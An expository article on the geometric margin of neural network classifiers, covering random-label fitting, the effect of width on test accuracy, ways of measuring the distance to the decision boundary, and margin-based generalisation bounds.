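# Geometric margin, network width and test accuracy in neural networks

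## Why networks that fit their training data equally well can differ on new data

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its geometric margin at a correctly labelled input is the distance from that input to the nearest point where the label changes. The idea dates from the 1960s, when it was used for flat surfaces that separate two groups of points. It is now part of one explanation of why neural networks, a family of classifiers common in image recognition, still do well on inputs outside the training data when they have far more adjustable numbers than training examples.

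### Scores, layers and loss

Research on this question often uses two collections of labelled images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains handwritten digits in greyscale, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and airplanes. Each image is a list of numbers, 784 of them for an MNIST digit, so it is also a point in a space with that many dimensions, and any two images in a collection are a measurable distance apart. Practitioners fit a classifier on one part of a collection, the training set, and hold back the rest as the test set. Training accuracy is the share of training images that the classifier labels correctly, and test accuracy is the same share for the test set. A classifier with high test accuracy is said to generalise.

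Most classifiers compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. The output margin of a labeled example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, which is positive exactly when the classifier is right.

A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, the adjustable numbers of the network, and hands the result to the next layer. Between layers the network applies a simple function to every number, very often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with three layers is then

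f(x) = W₃ a(W₂ a(W₁x)),

where the Ws are the weight matrices and f(x) is the list of class scores. Each number that a layer produces is the output of one neuron, and the width of the layer is its number of neurons. In convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image, width counts the filters' outputs, or channels. Doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the weights between them, so a wide network soon becomes overparameterised: it has far more weights than it needs to fit the training data.

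Training starts from random weights and lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for one example equals −log p, where p is e^(score of the correct class) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all classes. With two classes it reduces to log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the output margin, so it is close to zero when m is large and positive. Gradient descent computes how a slight change in each weight would alter the average loss, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a few examples at a time. A network that labels every training example correctly is called an interpolating network.

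### Fitting random labels

Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, stated what statisticians had long expected, that a classifier with many adjustable parameters will probably learn the training set without error but generalise poorly.

Large networks did not behave that way, as a simple experiment showed. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a convolutional network with 1,649,402 weights, a small version of Inception, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Without weight decay or altered copies of the images, two common aids to generalisation, it reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network again with the same settings. Training accuracy was again 100%, but test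 accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. It could hardly have been higher, because random training labels have no statistical relationship to the test labels, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains.

Networks with the same number of weights thus had test accuracies of 86% and 10%, so the number of weights cannot by itself explain test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. Their construction projects the examples onto a line, where they fall at n distinct positions. Each example gets its own neuron, which outputs zero up to a threshold just before that example and rises from there. The first example activates only the first neuron, the second only the first two, and so on, so one can set the output weights one after another without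 disturbing the labels already fitted. For the CIFAR-10 images in the experiment, which the researchers cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this takes 102,352 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network. Nobody would expect a network built this way to classify new images accurately.

A network should be able to fit the true training labels perfectly and still fail on the test set, so the comparison doesn't depend on changing the training task. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues describe fitting true labels on the training inputs together with random labels on the test inputs. The same method should work for their networks, which fitted training sets with any mixture of true and random labels. Perfect fits to the same training data can therefore differ in how well they predict new data, and the training procedure has to select one of them. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn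 (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe this as breaking a tie. A popular explanation is that training breaks the tie in favour of simple classifiers. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this explanation is incomplete because nobody has shown why that kind of simplicity should help on new data.

Adding weights to a network that already interpolates often improves it. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained networks of increasing width on 10,000 MNIST images:

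| Width | Weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,514 | 97.1% | 89.7% |
| 32 | 27,562 | 100% | 95.4% |
| 128 | 134,794 | 100% | 96.7% |
| 512 | 932,362 | 100% | 96.9% |
| 1,024 | 2,913,290 | 100% | 96.8% |

On MNIST, networks of width 32 and above fit the training set equally well, but those of width 512 make about a third fewer test errors than those of width 32. Most of that improvement comes at the smaller widths, and MNIST leaves little room for further improvement. On CIFAR-10, Johannsen's convolutional networks reached 65.8% test accuracy with 32 channels and 72.0% with 96, and all of them had training accuracy of at least 99.9%.

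It is less clear why width helps, and two proposed explanations do not involve the decision boundary. In 2019, Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, in *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*, tuned SGD separately at each width and found that the best test accuracy rose with width in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks (residual networks have connections that skip layers). SGD is noisy because each step uses only a few examples. When they held the noise at one level below the optimum, networks of different widths usually scored about the same, so the wide ones did better mainly because they tolerated more noise. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) gives the other explanation, that the last hidden layer of a wide network contains many near-copies of the same information and the network gains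 accuracy by averaging over them.

### The widest-margin line

The same problem arises in a two-dimensional example from Sterkenburg and colleagues, in which a shopper wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour (0 for dark green, 1 for dark brown) and its softness (0 for rock hard, 1 for mushy). Each mango is a point in a square. Suppose that all the bad mangoes in the sample score at most 0.3 on both scales and all the good ones score at least 0.7, with one bad mango at (0.3, 0.3) and one good mango at (0.7, 0.7).

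Infinitely many straight lines separate these two clouds, including the vertical line at colour 0.35 and the slanted line on which colour and softness add up to 1. Both have perfect training accuracy, but the vertical line passes 0.05 from the nearest bad mango, while the slanted one stays 0.28 from the nearest mango on either side. A new bad mango with colour 0.4 and softness 0.25 is a little browner than the bad ones in the sample and otherwise much like them. The vertical line misclassifies it as good, while the slanted line classifies it correctly.

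The slanted line has the widest possible margin, 0.28, because the two closest mangoes of opposite kinds are 0.57 apart and the line runs midway between them. In more than two dimensions, the line is replaced by a flat surface, or hyperplane. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, call the widest-margin hyperplane the optimal hyperplane and date the idea to 1965. The training points closest to it are the support vectors, which gave their name to the support vector machine, the classifier that grew out of this work. In the example, the two corner mangoes are the support vectors, and the others could move about within their clouds without shifting the line. Cortes and Vapnik started from a similar puzzle, that in a space of very many dimensions, not every hyperplane that separates the training data will generalise well. They used a wide margin to choose among them, though Boser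 and colleagues had already cautioned that the solution with the largest margin need not generalise best.

The decision boundary of a ReLU network is bent, made of flat pieces in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The geometric margin is still the distance from a correctly classified point to the nearest point on this boundary, but it is much harder to compute.

### Why the loss cannot rank interpolating networks

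When two networks fit their training data perfectly, the one with the lower training loss is not necessarily better. For a linear classifier with boundary w·x + b = 0, the distance from a point x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Doubling w and b doubles the score w·x + b but leaves the boundary where it was, so the loss can change even though the predictions don't. Boser and colleagues fixed the length of w to pick one solution out of infinitely many that differ only in scale.

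The weights of a ReLU network can also be rescaled without changing its predictions, as Peleg and Hein (2024) explain in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. The ReLU activation a satisfies a(cz) = c·a(z) for any positive number c, so multiplying one weight matrix by c multiplies every class score by c. (If the layers also add constants, multiplying both the weights and constants of the last layer by c has the same effect.) This preserves the order of the scores at every input, so all the predictions on training and test data, the decision boundary and every geometric margin stay the same.

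Multiplying a network's last layer by a positive constant changes its loss but not its classifications. In an interpolating network with two classes, a training example with an output margin of 0.5 has a loss of log(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.47. Multiplying the last layer by 10 raises the margin to 5 and lowers the loss to 0.007, and multiplying the original layer by 100 lowers the loss to about 2 × 10⁻²². Every training example in an interpolating network has a positive output margin, so the average loss also goes to zero as the multiplier grows. Rescaling can therefore give either of two interpolating networks the lower loss.

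The output margin also grows with c, so it has the same defect. Researchers therefore often divide it by a measure of the network's scale to get a normalised margin. The geometric margin does not need this correction because it is a distance between inputs.

### Three links and a control

The account of generalisation that rests on margins has three links:

1. Among the interpolating networks it could reach, gradient descent tends to reach those whose decision boundary lies far from the training data.
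2. The wider the network, the larger the margin that gradient descent reaches.
3. A larger margin gives higher test accuracy, for the reason that the slanted line beat the vertical one: a new example that falls near training examples of its own class stays on the right side.

The first link is a claim about implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to favor some interpolating networks over others without any instruction to do so. The bias would have to be implicit because the cross-entropy loss doesn't depend explicitly on distances between inputs. Such a bias is at least possible, since the loss of an interpolating network is still above zero and gradient descent keeps changing the weights after the network has stopped making training errors.

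Any link could fail while the others hold. Margins might grow with width while test accuracy rises for some other reason, such as averaging or tolerance of noise. Or large margins might be common among all the networks that fit the data, so gradient descent would not explain them. Measurements on trained networks alone cannot rule this out, and some researchers defend it. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022. They suggested that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the space, so almost any way of finding a fit would find a good one.

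Separating the effect of the architecture from that of gradient descent requires a way to fit the data without gradient descent. The simplest is random sampling, known as Guess and Check, which Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) describe in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* as drawing weight settings until one fits the training data. The resulting networks are typical of the fits that the architecture allows, at least under the chosen distribution of weights. Their average test accuracy shows what the architecture contributes, and any further accuracy from SGD comes from the training procedure. If both randomly sampled and SGD-trained networks improve as they widen, the architecture can account for the gain, whereas a gain only in SGD-trained networks points to SGD's implicit bias. Peleg and Hein ran this comparison at several widths and looked at margins as well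 as accuracy.

The drawback is the amount of computation required. With two classes and n training examples, a classifier that guessed at random would fit all the labels once in 2ⁿ tries, which is once in 65,536 for 16 examples and once in 4.3 billion for 32. Peleg and Hein therefore used only two classes and at most 32 training images. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 images in ten classes by using a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. To make that feasible, they restricted every weight to +1 or −1, and some runs still took more than three weeks.

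## How the distance to the decision boundary is measured

Comparing narrow networks with wide ones, or sampled networks with trained ones, requires a measure of margin that means the same thing for all of them. The geometric margin meets this requirement, but nobody can compute it exactly for networks of ordinary size, so researchers use substitutes. Some are lower bounds on the true distance, some are upper bounds, and others can err in either direction. The size of the error often changes with width, so a poor substitute can create a false effect of width or hide a real one.

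### From scores to distances

In symbols, with f_k(x) for the score of class k at input x and y for the correct class, the output margin is

m(x) = f_y(x) − (the largest f_j(x) over the other classes j).

The geometric margin is the Euclidean length of the shortest change δ that makes m(x + δ) zero. This length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual pixels. In most directions other than that of δ, the boundary is farther away.

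With two classes it is easier to work with a single function g, the score of one class minus the score of the other. It is positive where the network predicts the first class, negative where it predicts the second, and zero on the decision boundary. Its Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which g can turn a change of input into a change of output, so |g(x) − g(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖ for any two inputs x and z. If z lies on the boundary, g(z) = 0 and therefore

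|g(x)| = |g(x) − g(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖.

Dividing by L gives ‖x − z‖ ≥ |g(x)|/L. This holds for every point z on the boundary, including the nearest one, so the geometric margin is at least |g(x)|/L. Rescaling the weights doesn't affect the ratio, because g and L change by the same factor.

For a linear classifier, the bound is exact. The slanted line between the mangoes is where g = colour + softness − 1 equals zero, and g has slope √2 everywhere. At the bad mango (0.3, 0.3), the ratio of |g| to the slope is 0.4/√2, or about 0.28, which is the margin of that line.

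With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the correct class's score minus each other class's score. The guaranteed distance is the smallest of these differences after each is divided by its Lipschitz constant. Sometimes only the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores is known. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) shows that the difference between two scores can change at most √2 times as fast as the list, so m(x) divided by the product of √2 and that constant is still a guaranteed distance.

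The bound can be very weak when the slope of g varies. For example, a few ReLU neurons can build a network with a single input whose g has slope 10 between −0.1 and 0.1 and slope 0.1 everywhere else, with its decision boundary at 0. Training examples at 1 and −1 each have a geometric margin of 1. The value of g at 1 is 10 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.09, and L is 10, so the guaranteed distance is 0.109, about a ninth of the true one. The bound is this weak because L is the steepest slope of g over all inputs, and g is that steep only between −0.1 and 0.1.

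A guarantee at x depends only on the slopes near x, so a better bound is possible. If no slope within distance R of x exceeds L_R, the distance to the boundary is at least the smaller of R and |g(x)|/L_R. For the example at 1 with R = 0.9, the largest slope is 0.1 and |g(x)|/L_R is 10.9, so the guaranteed distance rises to 0.9.

### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, so L is the maximum length of the gradient of g with respect to the input, over the whole input space. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that finding this maximum exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for every large network. In practice, researchers replace L with a quantity they can compute, and it matters a good deal whether that quantity is larger or smaller than L.

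The usual upper bound comes from the weight matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so a difference between two inputs grows at most by the spectral norm of each matrix that it passes through, and the product of all the spectral norms is at least L. (If the last matrix produces two class scores instead of their difference, the product needs the extra factor √2, which is the same at every width.)

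A cruder upper bound uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal directions. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, so the Frobenius norm is at least as large. Dividing |g(x)| by either product keeps the guarantee, since a larger divisor only makes the resulting distance smaller.

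Peleg and Hein instead estimated L as the length of the largest gradient of g over the training and test inputs. This can't exceed the maximum over all possible inputs, so it is a lower bound on L. Dividing |g(x)| by this estimate therefore gives a value at least as large as |g(x)|/L. That value can exceed the true distance, so the guarantee no longer holds. In the one-input example, the slope is 0.1 at both data points, so the estimated margin is 1.09/0.1 = 10.9, almost eleven times the real one.

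Peleg and Hein nevertheless preferred the lower bound because it is usually much closer to L. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) gives good evidence for this. Khromov and Singh trained a small ReLU network to separate three classes of points in a square, a problem simple enough to check by brute force. The lower bound, the largest gradient over the training points, was 135.8. The largest gradient over a million points spread across the whole square was 144.2, and the upper bound, the product of spectral norms, was 389.1. For ResNet50, a residual network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training.

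They also looked for steep regions that the data might have missed. For a smaller residual network, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest gradients and measured the gradient at a million mixtures of them. The gradients there were longer, but less than twice as long. Adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images, which lie close to the boundary, raised the estimate only slightly. The behaviour in the one-input example is therefore possible, but trained image classifiers don't seem to behave that badly. The toy problem was a favourable case, though, because its classes overlapped and some training points lay close to the boundary, where the network changed fastest. If the classes are far apart, the training points may lie farther from the steep part.

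The survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan covers several methods between these extremes:

- SeqLip tightens the product of spectral norms. A network reaches that product only if the direction that one matrix stretches most lines up, after the ReLU, with the direction that the next matrix stretches most. If each matrix has one dominant direction and these are unrelated from layer to layer, the true constant is smaller by a factor of about π for each pair of neighbouring layers. For five layers that is a factor of 97. In trained networks the directions are not independent, so the actual correction differs.
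- LipSDP solves an optimisation problem that describes the ReLUs by inequalities. It gives a guaranteed upper bound at a much higher computational cost.
- CLEVER samples gradients near one input and fits a statistical distribution to the largest of them. It scales to large networks and often comes close, but it certifies nothing.
- LipMIP computes the constant of a ReLU network exactly within a bounded region, for two ways of measuring distance other than the Euclidean one. It is among the most expensive.

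### Two normalised losses

To compare whole networks, researchers have put the normalised margins of the training examples back into the cross-entropy loss and averaged. With labels y_i of +1 or −1, the normalised loss is the average over the training examples of

log(1 + e^(−y_i g(x_i)/N)),

where N is the normaliser. If N is the product of the Frobenius norms, this is the weight-normalised loss, which Chiang and colleagues used in their work on the volume hypothesis. If N is the largest gradient over the training and test inputs, it is the Lipschitz-normalised loss of Peleg and Hein. Rescaling a layer no longer changes either loss. A normalised margin of zero gives log 2, or about 0.69, so every interpolating network scores below that, and a lower value indicates a larger margin.

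Errors in the normalisers carry over to both losses. Because the losses average through a logarithm, what they measure also depends on the size of the normalised margins. If the margins are much smaller than 1, the loss is nearly linear and mostly reflects the average margin. If they are much larger than 1, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss. Storing pixels on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every distance by 255, so the choice of units can affect which network has the lower Lipschitz-normalised loss.

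### Why comparing widths is delicate

The Frobenius norm is a problem because it can grow with width even when the spectral norm does not. Let W be an m × m matrix with entries drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m. The squares of its m² entries average about 1/m, so they sum to about m, and the Frobenius norm is close to √m. By a standard result of random matrix theory, the spectral norm is close to 2 whatever the value of m. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) uses that theory to express bounds on L in terms of width, depth and the variance of the weights. The Frobenius and spectral norms are about 10 and 2 at m = 100, and about 20 and 2 at m = 400.

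Suppose two networks of widths 100 and 400 each have one such matrix, all their other layers contribute a factor of 1, and a training example has an output margin of 2 in both. Dividing by the spectral norm gives 1 at either width, for a loss of 0.31. Dividing by the Frobenius norm gives 0.2 in the narrow network and 0.1 in the wide one, for losses of 0.60 and 0.64. The wide network looks worse, although its matrix can't stretch an input any more than the narrow network's can. With four such matrices instead of one, the product of the Frobenius norms is 10,000 at width 100 and 160,000 at width 400, while the product of the spectral norms is 16 at both widths.

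The gap between the two norms depends on a matrix's rank, the number of independent directions in which it acts, and not on width alone. Doubling a network's width by copying every hidden neuron exactly and halving all the outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. Between two hidden layers, the new matrix consists of four copies of the old one, each halved, so its rank and both of its norms are the same as before. (In the first matrix both norms grow by √2 and in the last they shrink by √2, so the products of the norms across layers don't change either.) The Frobenius norm can be as much as √r times the spectral norm for a matrix of rank r, so widening the random matrix above, which has full rank, opens the gap. Peleg and Hein made this objection to the weight-normalised loss, and replacing it with their own loss reversed a published finding about width.

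The spectral product avoids the √m but has its own weakness. In *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) studied random networks with d inputs, one output, no bias terms and H hidden layers of width N, where the weights have variance 2/N in the hidden layers and 1 in the last. They proved that when N is large enough relative to d and H, the Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, within a constant factor of √(d·ln(eH)), which doesn't depend on N.

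The norm products depend on width. With two hidden layers and N much larger than d, the three matrices have spectral norms of about √2, 2√2 and √N, and their product is about 4√N. Their Frobenius norms are about √(2d), √(2N) and √N, and the product is about 2N√d. Making the network four times as wide therefore doubles the spectral product and quadruples the Frobenius product, while the true Lipschitz constant stays about the same. A margin normalised by either product falls as the network widens, even if the distance to the boundary does not change.

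The gradient-based estimate does better here. For Euclidean distance, Dirksen and colleagues found that the gradient at one fixed input matches their upper bound on L up to a depth-dependent factor of √ln(eH), which is 1.3 for two hidden layers. Their theorem covers Gaussian weights that have not been selected to fit data, so it applies only loosely to the networks that random sampling accepts, and even less to trained ones.

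Even after training, the two kinds of bound can still give different estimates of how width affects sensitivity. Khromov and Singh trained networks with hidden widths of 256 and 65,536 neurons on a small one-dimensional variant of MNIST. During training, the largest data gradient grew 63-fold in the narrow network and 40-fold in the wide one, while the spectral product grew 66-fold and 10-fold. The wide network's sensitivity therefore grew nearly two-thirds as much as the narrow one's when measured by the gradients, but less than a sixth as much when measured by the spectral product.

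### Estimating the distance directly

Other methods estimate the distance for each example without using L. The one that requires the least computation is the first-order distance, |g(x)| divided by the length of the gradient at x, which needs only one gradient per example. It is the distance from x to where g would reach zero if g were linear, so it is exact for a linear classifier. For a nonlinear g, the estimate is too large if g gets steeper on the way to the boundary, and it can be too small if g flattens out. In the one-input example it is 10.9, while the true distance is 1. For examples in the data set, the first-order distance is never smaller than the margin normalised by the largest gradient over the data, because that maximum includes the gradient at x.

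Adversarial search looks for an input that the network labels differently from x. The straight line from x to such an input must cross the boundary, so its length is an upper bound on the geometric margin. DeepFool repeats the first-order step. It moves to where the linear approximation reaches zero, computes a new gradient there and continues until the label changes. From the example at 1, its first step is 10.9 long and lands at −9.9, well past the boundary at 0. This gives an upper bound of 10.9, and repeatedly halving the interval along the same line would then locate the boundary. The Carlini–Wagner method minimises the length of the change plus a penalty for keeping the original label, and tries different weights for the penalty. It needs far more gradients than DeepFool.

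Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, ran a search of this type on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An ordinarily trained network had 95% accuracy on unaltered images, 51% when the search could make changes of length 0.1, and 2% at length 0.25. Almost every image therefore had a boundary within 0.25, since the search had found a point on the other side. A network whose training included adversarially altered images still had 80% accuracy at 0.25, though a better search might have found changes that this one missed. They limited the search to valid images, with every pixel between 0 and 1, which can only lengthen the distance compared with a search over all inputs.

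The same asymmetry affects comparisons between networks. If one network's gradients are less helpful to the search, that network will appear to have the larger margin even if its boundary is no farther away. Researchers comparing widths would need to confirm that the search works about equally well on narrow and wide networks, for example by repeating it with more steps and several starting points and checking that the distances stop shrinking.

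Exact verification removes that doubt but takes a great deal of computation. For any input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and g is linear for a fixed on/off pattern. Finding the nearest boundary point within one pattern is easy, and the geometric margin is the smallest such distance over all patterns. With k neurons whose state is uncertain, there may be 2ᵏ patterns, about a million for k = 20 and 10³⁰ for k = 100. Solvers avoid trying most of them, for example by bounding each neuron's input over a small region around x, as the Fast-Lip method in the survey does, and fixing the neurons that stay on or stay off throughout it. The worst-case computation still grows exponentially with k, and Paiton and colleagues call an exact solution infeasible for deep networks. Widening a network usually adds uncertain neurons, so exact margins are hardest to compute for the wide networks that the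 comparison needs.

### Margins in hidden layers

One can also measure the distance at a hidden layer. It is then how far the layer's output for x would have to move to change the predicted class. The first-order estimate still works, with the gradient taken with respect to that output instead of the pixels. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) reports that DeepFool is computationally infeasible at hidden layers because of their size.

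Distances measured in a hidden layer depend on the scale of the weights, a problem the geometric margin was meant to remove. Multiplying the weights into a layer by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 changes no predictions but makes every distance in that layer ten times as long. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) lists normalisation for scale as one reason its measure worked. The usual remedy is to divide each distance by the layer's total variation, a measure of how widely its outputs spread over the data. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes a version that averages these normalised margins within each layer and then across layers.

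This normalisation also corrects for width, at least when a layer is widened by copying neurons. Doubling a layer by copying each neuron and halving its outgoing weights shrinks the gradient at that layer by a factor of √2, so the first-order distance grows by √2 although the network computes the same function. The standard deviation of the layer's outputs also grows by √2, so the ratio is unchanged. However, the normalised distance is still measured between internal representations, which differ between networks of different widths, so it can't replace the geometric margin in the input space.

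| Measure | Guarantee about the geometric margin | Cost | Problem when widths differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output margin | None | One pass through the network | Depends on the scale of the weights, so not comparable even at one width |
| Output margin ÷ Frobenius product | Never too large, usually far too small | Negligible | Divisor grows with the rank of the matrices, which makes wide networks look worse |
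| Output margin ÷ spectral product | Never too large, often far too small | A few matrix multiplications per layer | Grows looser with width in random networks; trained ones vary |
| Output margin ÷ largest gradient over the data | None | One gradient per example | Depends on whether the data reach the steepest regions, which may vary with width |
| First-order distance | None | One gradient per example | Error depends on how sharply g bends near x |
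| Adversarial search | Never too small | Several to thousands of gradients per example | A network that is harder to search appears to have a larger margin |
| Exact verification | Exact | Exponential in the worst case | Out of reach for most wide networks |
| Hidden-layer margin | None | One gradient per example and layer | Grows with width unless divided by the spread of the layer's outputs |

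## Why a large margin should lower test error

So far, only the mango example supports the third link, from a distant boundary to better test accuracy. Statisticians have turned the idea behind that example into a theorem for linear classifiers that gives actual error rates. They have also proved several versions for neural networks, but these either replace the geometric margin with another quantity or give a guarantee too weak to use. Some researchers doubt that the usual method of proof can do better.

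### The bound for linear classifiers

Suppose that every input lies within distance R of the origin and that the classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where w has length 1. (Giving every input one extra coordinate takes care of a constant term.) With labels y of +1 or −1, the output margin y(w·x) is then the distance from the example to the boundary, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. Fix a distance γ, draw n training examples independently from some distribution, and call the probability of mislabelling a new example from that distribution the test error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such classifier satisfies

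test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The derivation in Mohri's lecture *Support Vector Machines* first replaces the count of errors with a smoother quantity, the ramp loss. This loss is 1 for a margin of zero or less, falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of γ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. Every error has a loss of 1, so the average ramp loss on new data is at least the test error. Every example with a margin of γ or more has a loss of 0, so the average on the training set is at most the share of training examples with margins below γ. The rest of the derivation limits the difference between the two averages.

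If the classifier were chosen before seeing the data, its training and test averages would be close by the law of large numbers. But training uses the data to choose the classifier, so the proof needs uniform convergence, a guarantee that holds for all the candidates at once. This guarantee is looser when the set of candidates has a larger Rademacher complexity. To compute this complexity, we give each training example a random sign, +1 or −1, by tossing a coin. We then multiply each classifier's output on each example by that example's sign and find the classifier with the largest average product. The Rademacher complexity is the mean of this maximum over all the coin tosses. It is large when, for almost any pattern of random signs, the set contains a classifier that can follow it.

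With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, the average loss on new data exceeds the training average by at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses, plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The ramp has slope 1/γ, where γ is the margin, so by Talagrand's contraction lemma the complexity of the losses is at most 1/γ times the complexity of the outputs. With a wide ramp, a small change in the classifier hardly changes its loss, so there is less to overfit.

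The bound on the complexity of the linear outputs does not depend on the input dimension. For given signs, the best w points along the signed sum of the inputs, and the maximum is the length of that sum divided by n. The sum is a random walk of n steps, none longer than R. The cross terms between different steps average to zero, so the walk's average squared length is at most nR² in any dimension. Its average length is therefore at most R√n, and the complexity is at most R/√n.

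For inputs of length at most 1, with n = 10,000, 99% confidence and no training example with margin below γ, the bound is 0.2 + 0.015 = 0.215 at γ = 0.1 and 0.1 + 0.015 = 0.115 at γ = 0.2, where 0.015 is the last term. Mohri also gives the classical bound for linear classifiers, which depends on the number of coordinates and ignores the margin. With 10,000 examples, it is about 0.76 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and exceeds 1 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, which makes it useless there.

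A few examples close to the boundary do little harm. If 2% of the training examples lie between 0.1 and 0.2 from the boundary and the rest lie farther away, setting γ = 0.2 gives 0.02 + 0.1 + 0.015 = 0.135, compared with 0.215 when γ is set to the smallest margin. Only the ratio R/γ matters, so changing the units of the pixels has no effect.

When every training example has a margin of at least γ, the error falls faster than this formula suggests. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) proves a bound whose main term, for inputs of length at most 1, is a constant times ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n). In the example, doubling the margin from 0.1 to 0.2 divides that term by about 3.2 instead of 2. The bound is the best possible up to the constant, because Grønlund and colleagues showed in 2020 that for some distributions a classifier with such a margin makes that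 many errors. This nearly settles the worst case for linear classifiers. For a particular distribution the bound is only an upper limit, and a linear classifier with a small margin can still have a low test error.

### Bounds that use the size of the weights

Rescaling can make a network's output margin arbitrarily large, so the output margin can't replace γ on its own. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that, for this reason, a network bound without a normaliser would be false.

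The first normalisers came from Peter Bartlett, who analysed margins in two-layer networks in the 1990s and argued in a 1998 paper that the size of the weights matters more than the size of the network. A proof in *Deep learning theory lecture notes* shows why this can be true. Suppose the absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to at most B. Each neuron then computes at most B times a weighted average of the outputs of the neurons below it, some with their signs reversed. Averaging doesn't increase the Rademacher complexity, because no average of a set of values exceeds the largest value in the set. Each layer therefore multiplies the complexity by at most 2B, however many neurons it has.

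Width doesn't appear in the result, but B may depend on it. A neuron with 100 incoming weights of size 0.1 has B = 10, and one with 400 weights of size 0.05 has B = 20, although both weight vectors have length 1. The factor 2B also compounds over the layers, and with B = 2 it reaches 1,024 after five of them. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir removed most of the repeated factor of 2 in 2018 with a bound that uses Frobenius norms. Wei, Lee and colleagues, in *Regularization Matters*, used that bound to get a guarantee that depends only on the normalised margin and the depth. They also observed that the largest normalised margin an architecture allows can't fall as the network widens, because a wide network can copy a narrow one by setting its extra weights to zero. The guarantee for the weights that attain this maximum therefore gets no worse with width, but this doesn't show that training finds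 those weights.

The best-known bound for deep networks is due to Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Take a ReLU network with D weight matrices. Let s_i be the spectral norm of the i-th matrix, and let b_i be the sum, over the neurons of that layer, of the length of each neuron's vector of incoming weights. The spectral complexity is

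C = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_D) × [(b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_D/s_D)^(2/3)]^(3/2).

Up to a constant and some logarithmic factors, the theorem then reads

test error ≤ (share of training examples with output margin at most γ) + R·C·ln(h)/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n),

where h is the largest number of inputs or outputs of any layer. This has the same shape as the linear bound, with γ/C in the place of the distance.

The proof replaces each weight matrix in turn with a nearby one from a finite list, so the number of networks to consider is the product of the list lengths. Each later layer multiplies an error introduced at one layer by at most that later layer's spectral norm, which is why the bound contains the product of the spectral norms. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the Rademacher complexity of all networks with a given product of spectral norms is at least proportional to that product. A proof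 that treats all such networks alike therefore can't remove the product from the bound.

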